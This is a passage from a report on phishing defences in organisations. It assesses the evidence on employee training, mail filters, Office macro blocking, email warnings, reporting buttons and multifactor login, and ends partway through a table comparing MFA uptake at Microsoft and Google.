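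Making both adjustments gives a larger effect than making one because standard software could not combine the weights with a separate term for each employee's remaining tendency to click. Some of the stable differences between employees are therefore probably still included in the 7.1 points. Hydari and colleagues treat 7.1 as an upper bound and 1.4 as a lower one. They conclude that 85% to 90% of the apparent effect may just reflect which employees are prone to clicking, but that figure depends on the lower bound. With the upper bound, it would be about 40%.

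They also show how badly a common method, comparing each employee with her own average, can go wrong. After a click, the employee's click rate appeared to fall by 8.8 points, a statistical artefact that a company could have presented as proof that its training worked. With only about ten messages per person, each click noticeably raises the employee's own average, so her other messages look better by comparison.

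These records cannot separate the effect of clicking from the effect of the lesson, because everyone who clicked went to the training page and nobody else did. The increase of 1.4 to 7.1 points might mean that the lesson made people careless, or that clicking reinforces a habit and the lesson didn't weaken it enough to compensate. To tell these apart, the university would have needed some employees who clicked but got no lesson. UC San Diego Health had such a group, and there the lessons helped slightly.

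In Hydari and colleagues' study, one click raised the chance of another by 6.2 percentage points after pages with none of the design features they studied. The increase was about 0.1 points after pages that both explained the feelings or mental shortcuts the message had exploited and urged people to report phishing. It would be a mistake to redesign a programme around this result, because the study used only 17 messages, and the pages that discussed feelings always followed lures that played on curiosity, which were themselves associated with less repeat clicking.

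The same caution applies to their finding that employees who stayed on the page for at least 20 seconds were slightly more likely to click again than those who left within ten. The researchers suspect that people learn from a friendly page that clicking has no bad consequences. But employees chose how long to stay, so those who stayed longer may already have been different.

### How quickly the skill fades

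In *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020) followed a German state surveying office that required all its staff, about 2,200 people, to attend a three- to four-hour tutorial on phishing, passwords and general security. Instructors showed example emails one at a time, asked the audience whether each was phishing, and explained the answer.

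The researchers then tested different groups of employees at different times, so that nobody could improve just by repeating the test. Each person judged 20 screenshots of emails, half of them phishing. Counting how many phishing emails people caught would have been misleading, since anyone can catch them all by calling every email phishing. Four participants did exactly that, and the researchers excluded them. They used a measure of sensitivity called d′ instead:

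d′ = z(share of phishing emails flagged) − z(share of genuine emails flagged)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who flags 80% of the phishing emails and 20% of the genuine ones has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, while guessing gives a d′ of 0.

The average was 1.11 before the tutorial, 2.13 immediately after it and 1.60 four months later. Detection of phishing emails rose from 62% to 80% immediately after the tutorial. At six and eight months, trained employees no longer did significantly better than untrained ones.

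This result doesn't show that the skill vanished between months four and six. The groups were small, with 72 people before the tutorial and 37 at six months, so the comparison has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.44. The four-month gain of 0.49 was barely detectable, and a slightly smaller gain at six months could not have been distinguished from no gain.

Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues (2022), in *Phishing awareness and education*, put similar material online for students and found that the students still scored higher five months later than before the training. But the study had no untrained comparison group, paid volunteers to take part, and used the same screenshots in all three tests. Ho and colleagues, however, cite research in which scores returned to their starting level after four or five months, and one study in which the gain from a single session was gone after a month.

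All of these tests measure how well people spot phishing when they know to look for it, which is the easiest version of the task. In the click data from UC San Diego Health, however, employees who had just taken the annual course failed as often as those who had taken it eleven months earlier. If knowledge fades within about half a year and clicking doesn't change as it fades, the knowledge probably wasn't preventing many clicks.

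### What people do learn

The best evidence for training shows that people learn from it. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of 69 studies. It measures effects with d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (unrelated to d′). If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.75 means the average trained person does better than about 77% of untrained people.

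- All outcomes together: d = 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.92)
- Knowledge, attitudes and other predictors of behaviour: d = 1.02 (0.58 to 1.46)
- Behaviour: d = 0.36 (−0.09 to 0.80)

The headline figure of 0.75 is a poor guide to whether people click less. *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, reports that 48 of the studies measured things like knowledge, attitudes and intentions, while 33 measured behaviour. The behaviour measures included self-reports as well as objective measures such as clicks on phishing emails. People who have just taken a course have a reason to describe their habits favourably.

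Prümmer and colleagues go too far in concluding that current training shows a "clear inability" to change behaviour, because their interval for behaviour includes both zero and 0.80, which would be a large effect. The field trials are more informative. The odds ratio of 0.905 at UC San Diego Health converts to a d of roughly 0.06, about a sixth of the pooled estimate for behaviour and far below the estimate for knowledge.

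Ho and colleagues cite two field studies with more favourable results. Siadati and colleagues analysed eight months of embedded training at a company with 19,000 employees and concluded that people got better at spotting persuasive messages. A study of 7,089 Korean organisations found that those that spent more time on training tended to have fewer security incidents. Neither study was a randomised trial, and organisations that spend more time on training may well put more into the rest of their security too.

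The 19% lower odds after a completed interactive exercise remain the most promising result from a large trial. Employees had to answer every question to finish, so those who did had at least seen the material. The confidence interval runs from 10% to 27%, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but self-selection is still a possible one. If the exercise itself taught people, completing several ought to help more than completing one. Each additional completed exercise was associated with 7% lower odds, but this estimate was not statistically significant. A trial could settle the question by randomly choosing which employees must finish.

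### Is it rational to ignore security advice?

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, offered a different explanation of why people learn the rules and don't follow them. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), he argued that users who ignore security advice are making a reasonable economic choice. The advice is meant to protect them from the direct losses of an attack, but Herley thought the effort of following it was usually a far greater burden than those losses. The average internet user at the time had 25 password-protected accounts, so even simple advice about passwords meant a lot of work.

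The arithmetic compares a small burden on everyone with a large loss to a few. Take an invented company with 1,000 employees, each of whom spends one minute a day checking links:

- Time: 1,000 people × 220 working days × 1 minute ≈ 3,670 hours a year
- Cost at $40 an hour: about $147,000 a year

If phishing would otherwise cost the company $100,000 a year, the checking costs more than it saves even if it stops every attack. If the losses would be $1 million a year, it pays for itself once it prevents about 15% of them.

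Early responses from practitioners were enthusiastic. *Rational Ignorance* (2009), on the security blog Shostack + Friends, welcomed the paper. In *When Security Doesn't Make Sense*, Platt (2011) agreed with it and told his fellow developers that they were at fault for giving instructions they should have known people wouldn't follow.

However, a typical year makes vigilance look less valuable than it is, because losses from phishing are very uneven. A company might lose almost nothing for nine years and then several million dollars in the tenth. Employees also don't bear most of the loss themselves. If a hospital accountant gives away her password, the hospital and its patients do, so ignoring the advice may be rational for her and still be bad for the hospital.

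But Herley's argument applies even when training works, because following good advice can take staff time worth more than the losses it prevents. An organisation that wants its staff to spend time on security has to count that time as an expense. The argument also predicts roughly what Ho and colleagues observed, which is that busy people closed the page. It can't show that they were weighing whether the training was worth their time, and an employee who left in under a second probably wasn't.

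### What training costs and why organisations keep it

At the German surveying office, a compulsory course of three to four hours for 2,200 people comes to between 6,600 and 8,800 hours, or the working year of four or five employees, not counting the instructors' time. The online version that Berens and colleagues gave to students took 108 minutes on average. Embedded training takes far less time, mainly because people don't read it.

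Other drawbacks are harder to quantify. Besides the price of the service, Ho and colleagues list stress, security fatigue and lower confidence among the burdens that earlier researchers found. Most employees whom Lain and colleagues interviewed thought the tests were a good idea, but they disagreed about compulsory training. Some wanted more exercises, while one complained of a burden on top of all the other courses. Their company had run such tests for years, so staff elsewhere may be less tolerant.

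Organisations keep training employees partly for reasons that have little to do with how well it works. Ho and colleagues note that many use training partly to satisfy regulations or insurance guidelines, and UC San Diego Health ran its programme partly to meet external regulatory requirements. Training suits this purpose because an auditor can check completion records much more easily than whether employees pay attention to their email. Even so, on average about 16% of the hospital's employees were overdue for the annual course at any given time.

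The rules often set the interval too. According to Reinheimer and colleagues, standards such as PCI DSS, which covers organisations that handle payment cards, usually require training every twelve months. They think this should change, since the gains they measured had faded by six months. The surveying office had to train its staff every year for compliance, and it decided to add a short video or interactive reminder every six months. In the study, these reminders brought employees' scores back above the level before the tutorial, and the improvement lasted at least another six months. By then, however, the researchers could match only 17 people in the video group and 12 in the interactive one. At about eight minutes each, a reminder for all 2,200 employees would take around 290 hours, less than a twentieth of the time the tutorial took.

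## Mail filters, warnings and reporting buttons

A reminder every six months is cheap, but unlike a mail filter, it still depends on the employee noticing the phishing message when it arrives.

### How a filter checks a message

Anyone can write a false address in the "From" line of an email, so the receiving system begins by checking the sender. It relies on three standards:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail, so that receivers can spot mail from any other server.
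- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature, which shows that the message really came from the domain and that nobody altered it on the way.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) ties both checks to the address in the "From" line and lets the owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

Rozema and Davis describe the later checks at the financial technology firm where they ran their trial. A mail gateway compares the sender, links and attachments with lists of known threats. It can open an attachment in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, to see whether the file does anything harmful. Gateways often rewrite links so they can check the destination again when somebody clicks. Doubtful messages go into quarantine until someone releases or deletes them. If the security team discovers a campaign after delivery, the system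 can remove the messages from inboxes.

Sender authentication establishes which domain a message came from, but a criminal can send mail from a properly configured domain too. On 1 June 2026, one attacker reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). In some of the messages, the attacker posed as the chief executive and asked staff to pay a salary into a new bank account. These messages passed SPF and DKIM checks and contained no link or attachment for a gateway to examine.

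### The price of a stricter filter

A filter can't classify every message with certainty, so an administrator has to decide how suspicious a message must look before the filter blocks it. Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails a day, 1,000 of them phishing. A permissive setting might catch 95% of the phishing and wrongly block 0.1% of the genuine mail, while a strict one might catch 99% of the phishing and wrongly block 1% of the genuine mail.

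| Setting | Phishing that gets through | Genuine mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 50 | 99 |
| Strict | 10 | 990 |

The strict setting stops 40 more phishing messages but blocks 891 more genuine ones, about 22 for each extra attack it stops. The ratio is this high because genuine mail outnumbers phishing by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate blocks many genuine messages. While losing a newsletter does no harm, losing a purchase order or a patient's test results might do a lot. Lain and colleagues note that organisations often choose permissive settings for this reason.

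Most of the evidence on filters comes from vendors' own counts, because a company could hardly switch off the filter for half its staff to run a randomised trial. Google says Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. Even at that rate, up to 15 million a day could get through. The percentage is hard to verify, because a provider can count only the missed messages it later finds out about.

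Some malware gets past email gateways. HP sells software that isolates malware on the user's computer, and IT-Online reports that at least 11% of the email threats HP caught between January and March 2026 had already passed one or more gateway scanners. This figure is not the share of all attacks that gateways miss, because HP's software never sees most of the messages that gateways block.

### Gmail's rules for senders

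In 2022 Google began to require some form of authentication for email sent to Gmail addresses. Kumaran (2023), a product manager at Gmail, reported in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75%. Kumaran also announced stricter rules for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail. From February 2024 these senders had to authenticate their mail properly, let people unsubscribe with one click and keep spam complaints below a set level.

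Google later said that the new requirements had cut unauthenticated messages to Gmail users by 65%, or 265 billion fewer messages in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders had started following good security practice. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* takes these figures from a Forbes article. Valimail sells email authentication, and Google was measuring the success of its own policy.

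Even so, these are big changes for a rule that required nothing from the people reading the email. Google required senders to authenticate their messages, and could refuse mail from those who didn't, rather than relying on users to check who really sent each one.

A drop in unauthenticated mail doesn't measure a drop in phishing, because legitimate senders and criminals alike leave the count once they start signing their mail. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, comes closest to measuring harm, reporting that Gmail users complained of 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. But Google had also introduced several AI models that year, one of which blocked 20% more spam than before, and Wen credits new security features in general, so we can't tell from this figure how much the sender rules contributed.

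The rules also left a gap that only domain owners can close. *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, by Chenard, reports a scan of popular web domains on 14 August 2026. Only 58.1% had a DMARC record, and 64.0% of those asked receivers to quarantine or reject mail that failed the check, which works out to about 37% of all the domains. The rest either had no policy or were only monitoring, so a criminal forging their exact address would meet less resistance.

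Valimail (2026) reports somewhat higher figures, 78% with a record and 42% enforcing it, probably because it looked at a different set of domains. In Valimail's view, the big mailbox providers persuaded domain owners to publish a record but not to enforce it. Chenard also runs an email authentication company, so both sources have a commercial interest, but anyone can check the figures by looking up the records.

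According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail began enforcing its sender rules more strictly in November 2025, temporarily or permanently rejecting messages that break them.

### Blocking macros by default

A macro is a small program inside a document, such as one that fills in a spreadsheet automatically. For years, attackers emailed Word and Excel files containing malicious macros and told recipients they had to enable the macros to see the content. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros by default in Office files from the internet. Users could still run them, but according to Computer Weekly, they first had to click through and read additional information.

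Attackers used macros much less afterwards. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that their use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. In the same data, campaigns using the most common kind of macro fell from just under 70 in the first month to just over 21 in the last, according to Computer Weekly. A year later, it reported that macros had barely appeared in any campaign Proofpoint observed in 2023. IBM found that spam emails carrying documents with macros fell by 93% over a year.

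Proofpoint and IBM are security vendors, and each sees only part of the world's email. Both compared attacks before and after the change, the same design that makes vendors' training figures hard to interpret. A single criminal group can change these figures. For example, Proofpoint attributes a jump in one type of macro in March 2022 to the group behind the Emotet malware.

The case for crediting the default is stronger here, though, because attackers switched to files that avoided the block. Windows attaches a hidden mark to files from the internet, and Office uses it to decide which macros to block. If an attacker put the document inside a container file, such as an ISO disk image, the container got the mark but the document inside did not. Proofpoint found that campaigns using container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175% over the same months in which macro use declined. Campaigns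 using shortcut files alone rose by 1,675%, though Proofpoint doesn't give the starting number, which may have been tiny.

Microsoft fixed the ISO loophole in November 2022. According to CrowdStrike's *QakBot eCrime Campaign Leverages Microsoft OneNote Attachments*, malicious ISO files then declined, and from January 2023 criminals turned to OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. Their files showed a picture of an "Open" button with a malicious script behind it. Attackers probably gave up macros because of Microsoft's block, since they moved first to files that escaped it and then away from those too once Microsoft closed the gap.

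### How much attackers lost by switching

The drop in macros overstates the benefit to users if attackers infected the same people by other means. None of these vendors reports how many computers were infected before and after the change, and a percentage fall in one file type can't be weighed against a percentage rise in another without the totals.

Attackers seem to be worse off. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes criminals who used to repeat the same method and now keep testing new ones, with no reliable technique that all of them have adopted. Experimenting takes time and skill, and some attempts fail, but defenders also have to recognise more kinds of attack. Macros haven't disappeared completely. HP (2026) still found malicious Excel macros aimed at Spanish speakers early this year.

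By the second quarter of 2026, HTML files made up 38% of the malicious attachments that Microsoft detected, PDFs 27% and Word documents only 9%. Between 94% and 96% of attacks with attachments tried to steal login details, usually through a fake sign-in page, and only 4% to 6% delivered traditional malware. Blocking macros doesn't stop an employee from typing a password into a fake page. Microsoft also found that 78% of email threats in the first quarter relied on links rather than attachments.

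Attackers can also avoid email. Microsoft found that malicious calls through Teams, its workplace chat program, had reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level by the end of June. The callers often pretend to be from the IT help desk. Chat traffic usually doesn't pass through the mail gateway, so even a perfect mail filter would not stop these calls.

Still, blocking one route does not always send the same number of attacks down another. In March 2026 Microsoft led an operation against Tycoon2FA, a service that rents out phishing tools. The service accounted for an average of 15.1 million messages a month in the second half of 2025, but by June 2026 this had fallen to 1.2 million. No other service took over at a similar scale in those months. Tycoon2FA was behind only a small share of all phishing, so the takedown did not make email safe.

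### Warnings on suspicious messages

Some messages look suspicious, but not suspicious enough to block. A mail program can put a warning on these and let the employee decide.

Lain and colleagues tested email warnings in the same 15-month trial in which trained employees did worse than untrained ones. They randomly assigned participants to three groups of about equal size. One group saw no warning on the simulated phishing messages, and another saw a short banner in the usual Outlook style saying the email looked suspicious. The third saw a longer banner that also listed reasons, such as a link whose text did not match its real destination. Each group received roughly 39,300 messages.

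| Warning | Clicks | Share of messages clicked | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 | 10.1% | 2,994 |
| Short | 1,427 | 3.6% | 998 |
| Detailed | 1,289 | 3.3% | 893 |

The short warning cut clicks by 64%, or about 6.5 percentage points, and dangerous actions, such as submitting a password, by two-thirds. These are very large effects for a sentence at the top of an email, and with groups of this size they can't plausibly be due to chance.

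The detailed warning had no statistically significant advantage over the short one. This fits Lain and colleagues' later idea that employees need a reminder more than an explanation. If people clicked because they couldn't recognize a suspicious link, a banner pointing to it should have helped more than one that just urged caution.

The trial's main weakness is that the warnings appeared only on test phishing emails, and not on real emails that the company's filter found suspicious but let through. Because the warnings were always right, participants had good reason to obey them. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have fallen for one test and then learned that the banner meant phishing, or even that it meant an exercise.

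Real warnings are wrong much more often. Suppose the invented company delivers the messages that only the strict setting would have blocked, with a warning on each. Employees then see 931 warnings a day, and 891 of them, about 96%, are false alarms on genuine mail. An employee who checks the first twenty and finds nothing wrong might reasonably stop checking. Some organisations label all mail from outside, as CrowdStrike recommends. The label is accurate, but nearly all the messages that carry it are harmless.

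Lain and colleagues cite earlier research in which frequent warnings lost some of their effect as people got used to them. Their own trial can't show how large that loss would be.

A real filter will also miss some phishing messages, whereas the company in the trial knew which messages were phishing and could mark all of them. At the invented company, 50 phishing messages reach inboxes each day under the permissive setting, and 40 of them carry a warning. If the warnings worked as well as they did in the trial and all the messages were equally tempting, clicks would fall by about half instead of 64%. That would still be a good result, so the most important thing to test is whether the warnings still work after six months of false alarms. A company could test this by putting warnings on both genuine and simulated messages at realistic rates and comparing clicks with those of a group that sees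 no warnings.

### Reporting buttons

Warnings protect the person who reads them, but a reporting button can also protect that person's colleagues, because one employee's report can lead the security team to remove a message from everyone's inbox. The button combines human and technical controls. An employee notices a message that the filter missed, and software then checks it and acts on it across the organization.

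The company in Lain and colleagues' trial added a reporting button to Outlook for about 21,000 employees. Reported emails went to a second automated system, which could be slower and stricter than the main filter. It followed links, for instance, and its false alarms mattered less because it was not blocking anyone's mail. IT staff could then confirm or overrule its classification.

About 10% of employees' reports on simulated messages arrived within five minutes of delivery, 20% within fifteen minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate for all 15 months, with no significant sign of fatigue.

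This steady flow of reports came from only 29% of the participants. Office workers who used computers for varied tasks reported 22% of the simulated messages they received, while shop staff and others who mainly used a single program reported 7.6%. The second group was also the most likely to click. Even if many employees never report anything, reports from careful ones can protect them.

Lain and colleagues put the average accuracy of employees' reports at 68%, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. Those figures appear to include the simulated messages, which made up well over half of all reports. Of the 7,191 other emails that employees reported, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. The rest, about 18%, were malicious.

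The automated system handled most of these reports, and IT staff had to decide only 689 cases, or about one and a half a day. They overruled the system in 50. A security team that had to read every report by hand might soon find the button more work than it was worth, but with this kind of support, the organisation can encourage employees to report whenever they are in doubt.

Employees also used the button to report real phishing, sending 918 such reports in the last five months of the trial. The researchers searched for similar emails and linked these reports to 252 campaigns comprising 28,830 messages, all of which had got past the main filter. They conclude that reporting would have detected these campaigns soon after they began. This is promising, but it is an estimate of what the company could have stopped, and the study doesn't measure how many clicks or compromised accounts the reports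 prevented.

Their estimate of how fast a company could react also depends on how many people the attacker targets. They imagine 100 employees receiving the same phishing email, which would produce between 8 and 25 reports, with at least one inside five minutes "with high probability". If each report has a 10% chance of arriving that quickly, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is:

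- With 8 reports: 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%
- With 25 reports: 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%

The lower figure is not much above 50%. An attack on 1,000 employees would almost certainly draw an early report, but one aimed at five people in the finance department might draw none. Two-thirds of the participants saw warnings on the simulated messages, and these warnings may have prompted some of the reports.

Lain and colleagues found that employees who received confirmation of a correct report later reported more. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers moved people who had reported only genuine emails into the group without positive feedback, even if they had been eligible for it. Thanking people for a correct report still takes so little effort that it is worth doing.

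### Whether a report comes before the first click

Rozema and Davis checked, for each lure in each of the trial's three groups, whether anyone reported the simulated message before anyone clicked on it. Such a report would give the security team at least a chance to remove the message before it did any harm. In their summary, a report came first in 36% to 55% of these combinations of lure and group.

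Their detailed results don't match that range. The overall share was 53% of the 17 lures that drew both clicks and reports. By group, it was 67% for the controls, 75% after the lecture course and 29% after the course with exercises. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, so they don't show that training improved the odds. The 462 controls were spread over 19 lures, so each lure reached about 24 of them and would typically have drawn two clicks and two reports, which is very little to base a percentage on.

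Rozema and Davis describe the result as substantial organisational resilience, which seems generous. Across the trial, 10.4% of recipients clicked and 9.6% reported, so if both groups acted at about the same speed, a report would come first 48% of the time by chance. A company could improve those odds by getting more people to report or fewer to click. For example, warnings that cut clicks by two-thirds without affecting reports would raise the figure to about 73%.

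When a report did come before the first click, it typically arrived around 30 minutes earlier. An analyst at lunch could easily miss that window, and Rozema and Davis suggest that organisations would need automated responses to make use of it. A later report is still useful, because removing the message protects everyone who hasn't opened it yet.

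## Login changes that make stolen passwords less useful

After an employee types her password into a fake login page, reporting the page won't get the password back. Whether the attacker can then get into her account depends on what the login requires besides the password.

### Codes, prompts and keys

The real site texts a short code to the employee's phone, and an attacker who has only her password can't read it. This stops criminals who buy passwords in bulk or guess them with software. But an attacker who relays her login through a fake page can ask for the code there too and use it before it expires. An attacker may also persuade her phone company to give them control of her number.

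An app prompt gives her nothing to copy, because she taps "yes" or "no" on her phone. It can also show the login's location and type of device, which may help her notice that something is wrong. However, an attacker who relays her login triggers the prompt just when she expects one. An attacker with only the password can send prompts repeatedly until she approves one to make them stop. Some apps prevent this by requiring her to type in a number from the login screen, but a relaying attacker can display that number on the fake page.

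With a security key, or a passkey on a phone or laptop, the user no longer has to judge whether a login page is genuine. When she registers the device with a site, it creates a pair of linked keys for that site alone, keeps one secret and gives the site the other. At each login, the site sends a fresh random number, and the device uses its secret key to sign that number together with the address of the site the browser is actually visiting. Even if a fake page fools her, the device normally finds no key for that page's address and signs nothing. If an attacker did get a signature made for the wrong address, the genuine site would reject it. Apps that generate codes can't offer this protection because they can't see which site she is visiting, as Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) explain in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*.

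### Google's login challenges

Google requires extra proof of identity when a login looks suspicious, even if the user has never turned on MFA. Doerfler and colleagues studied how often these challenges stopped real attackers. Starting from logins by known bots and accounts that phishers or targeted attackers had hit, they searched Google's records from February to May 2018 and found 300,000 challenges to bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to targeted attackers.

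| Challenge | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% (±9) |
| Texted code | 100% | 96% | 76% (±6) |
| Code from an authenticator app | 100% (±3) | 94% (±7) | Too few cases |
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | Too few cases |
| Naming the phone number on file | 100% (±16) | 26% | 50% (±20) |
| Naming the last login location | 100% (±28) | 10% (±2) | Too few cases |

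The phishers already had working passwords, so most of them would have gotten in if the login had required nothing else. This makes up for the lack of a control group, but the rows still aren't fully comparable, because Google chose each challenge based on what the account had on file. People with a registered phone got the strong challenges and may have been more careful in other ways.

The 99% is also a rate per challenge rather than per attack. Phishers skipped 45% of the phone prompts to try a different challenge, and Doerfler and colleagues counted each skip as a success for the defence. Measured by account, Google's system kept out 92% of attacks that began with phishing. That figure is lower partly because it includes accounts with no phone registered and logins that Google never challenged.

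The perfect score for security keys is based on very few cases, so it has a 28-point margin of error. Keys also stopped both of the targeted attackers who encountered them. The way keys work is a better reason to trust them than these small samples.

A better-worded warning in the text message that delivers a login code can make people less likely to give the code away. Doerfler and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers persuaded 50% of participants to hand over a texted code. When the message contained a better-worded warning, 8% did.

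### Microsoft's business accounts

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known measurement of MFA in workplaces. Microsoft staff studied business accounts that showed suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of sessions by hand and confirmed 1,525 compromises of accounts with MFA and 15,195 of accounts without it.

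Most compromises never reach a reviewer, so the researchers used a method from epidemiology to estimate the total. They estimated what share of all compromises the reviewed cases represented, then scaled up:

- With MFA: about 59,000 compromised accounts, or 0.0079% of the group
- Without MFA: about 7.1 million, or 1.0071%
- Reduction in risk: 1 − 0.0079 / 1.0071 ≈ 99.2%

The result depends heavily on the scaling. Each confirmed case counts as 39 compromises in the MFA group and 466 in the non-MFA group. The two percentages imply that each group had around 700 to 750 million accounts, so the confirmed cases alone would give a reduction of roughly 90%. The scaling may well be right, since reviewers probably saw a larger share of the compromises where MFA was in use, but Meyer and colleagues don't explain why the two factors differ so much. Organisations that use MFA also tend to have better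 overall security, and this comparison doesn't adjust for that.

Their second analysis partly avoids both problems. Among 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, they found 7,861 that had MFA and that attackers had definitely tried to enter with the password. MFA stopped 98.56% of these attacks. The researchers call this a 98.56% reduction in risk, which assumes that every attack would have succeeded without MFA. That assumption slightly overstates the benefit, but an attacker with the right password usually does get into an account without MFA.

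Texted codes failed in 1.66% of these cases and Microsoft's authenticator app in just under 1%, so both stopped more than 98% of the attacks. The app's failure rate was 40.8% lower, although Meyer and colleagues describe this as texts being 40.8% less effective.

Microsoft also likes to point out that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts don't have MFA. This sounds like a reduction of 99.9%, but if only 10% of accounts had MFA and it did nothing at all, 90% of hacked accounts would still lack it. With 10% coverage, the reduction works out as follows:

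1 − (0.1% / 10%) / (99.9% / 90%) ≈ 99.1%

So the more dramatic figure is roughly consistent with what Meyer and colleagues found.

### Relayed logins and stolen tokens

Microsoft (2025) wrote in its *Digital Defense Report* that modern MFA still cuts the risk of a compromised identity by more than 99%. The figure has no comparison group, but a breakdown of attacks from April to June 2025 helps explain how it can stay so high. Of those attacks, more than 97% were attempts to guess passwords in bulk. Malware that steals login tokens accounted for 2.4%, relayed logins for 0.24% and direct attacks on MFA for 0.0033%.

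These figures are shares of attempted attacks, and most password guesses fail even without MFA. A relayed login is far more likely to succeed because the attacker has already fooled someone. Ordinary MFA protects an organisation against nearly all attacks by number, but rare kinds, such as relayed logins, may account for a large share of the remaining break-ins.

Relaying logins no longer takes much skill either, because attackers can rent a phishing service that does it. Tycoon2FA, one such service that Microsoft disrupted in March 2026, relayed logins to get past MFA that isn't phishing-resistant. Google's 2018 data predates Tycoon2FA, so the 96% for texted codes may be too optimistic today.

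Phishing-resistant logins stop the relay, but an attacker can get around them. Malware on the employee's laptop can copy the token that keeps her signed in after a genuine login. An attacker can also ask her to grant a malicious app access to her account. She never gives away a credential, and according to Microsoft, the app can keep its access even after she resets her password.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant MFA covered 99.97% of user and device combinations inside the company by July 2026. That coverage is impressive for such a large company, but the progress report doesn't give the number of account takeovers it prevented. It also reports that more than 99% of full-time employees completed a compulsory security course, which likewise doesn't show whether break-ins fell.

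### Lockouts and account recovery

Any login check that blocks thieves will sometimes block the account's owner too. Doerfler and colleagues found that 88% of logins by Google users with two-factor authentication succeeded in the same session, compared with 90% for people using only a password. Within a week, 98% of the two-factor users and 96% of the password-only users had got in.

Unexpected challenges caused more trouble. Only 48% of people challenged on an unfamiliar device got in during that session, though 97% did within a week. Some of those who failed were probably hijackers, but waiting as long as a week would be a problem for a nurse who needs patient records.

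The researchers think education and habit explain why the two-factor users did so well. But most of those users had chosen the feature, so they may have been people who keep a phone within reach. Compulsory MFA also covers people who don't keep a phone nearby or don't have a suitable one.

Good design can reduce the problems that two-factor login causes for users. When GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, began requiring two-factor login in 2023, it asked users to check their settings 28 days after setup. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) credits this check with helping 25% of users to fix a mistake or replace a lost factor. Support tickets about two-factor login fell by a third even as more people used it. A second factor can also help people who forget their passwords. At Microsoft, the share of consumer account holders who could recover a password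 without help rose from under 20% to over 90% between 2014 and 2019, after the company began to require a second factor.

But an attacker may be able to use the same recovery process as the account's owner. Someone can phone the help desk, pretend to be an employee who has lost her phone, and ask the staff to register a new one. If they agree, the attacker gets a valid second factor without defeating the old one. A security key can't prevent this, because the weak point is the procedure for replacing it. Recovery by email has a similar problem. In the Google data, phishers passed 8% of the challenges that sent a code to a backup email address, and Doerfler and colleagues suspect that some had already broken into the backup account.

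Very strict account recovery checks would lock out more genuine users. Organisations have to weigh those lockouts against the added security, and the strictest checks make most sense for administrators and others whose accounts an attacker could use to do the most harm.

### Uptake when MFA is optional

A login method that stops 99% of attacks protects only the people who use it. In *Introducing security defaults* (January 2020), Weinert, who worked on identity security at Microsoft, reported that at most about 9% of users in organisations ever encountered MFA on Microsoft's business login service. He wrote that this was despite "marketing, tweeting, and shouting from the rooftops".

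Technical knowledge doesn't seem to be enough to get people to turn on two-factor authentication. GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer*, published before the requirement took effect, put two-factor use at about 16.5% among active GitHub users and 6.44% among users of npm, a service for sharing JavaScript packages. Many users of both services write software for a living and could have set it up in minutes.

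The 2026 survey found a similar gap, with 23% of security professionals saying that their MFA was optional. The respondents were 1,890 technology and security staff at companies with at least 500 employees, and 82% of them had received security training from their employer. Sataua notes that the survey was run by Yubico, which sells security keys, and Okta, which sells login services, and that they announced a partnership alongside it. Both therefore stand to benefit commercially from their conclusion that companies need stronger logins. The 23% also includes anyone whose organisation exempts even one minor application or service from compulsory MFA.

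The survey also doesn't show that training failed to produce adoption, since most employees can't decide whether their company requires MFA, however well trained they are. Administrators make that decision, so the default settings they start with are very important.

### Three companies change the setting

In October 2019, Microsoft introduced security defaults, a package of settings that requires all users to register for MFA and blocks old login methods that can't support it. New organisations on its service started with the package on, but administrators could switch it off. By January 2020 it covered more than 60,000 new organisations and another 5,000 that had opted in. Only a few hundred had opted out, mostly to set up their own, more detailed access rules.

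Google began enrolling people in two-step verification automatically in 2021. GitHub went further and made it compulsory for selected contributors.

| Company | Uptake when optional | What changed | Uptake afterwards | Reported effect on compromises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 9% of business users | On by default for organisations, compulsory for their users | 94% of customers in one group of 20 million kept it | 80% lower than among all organisations |
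| Google | Not reported | Automatic enrolment of selected accounts | Over 150 million people enrolled | 50% lower |
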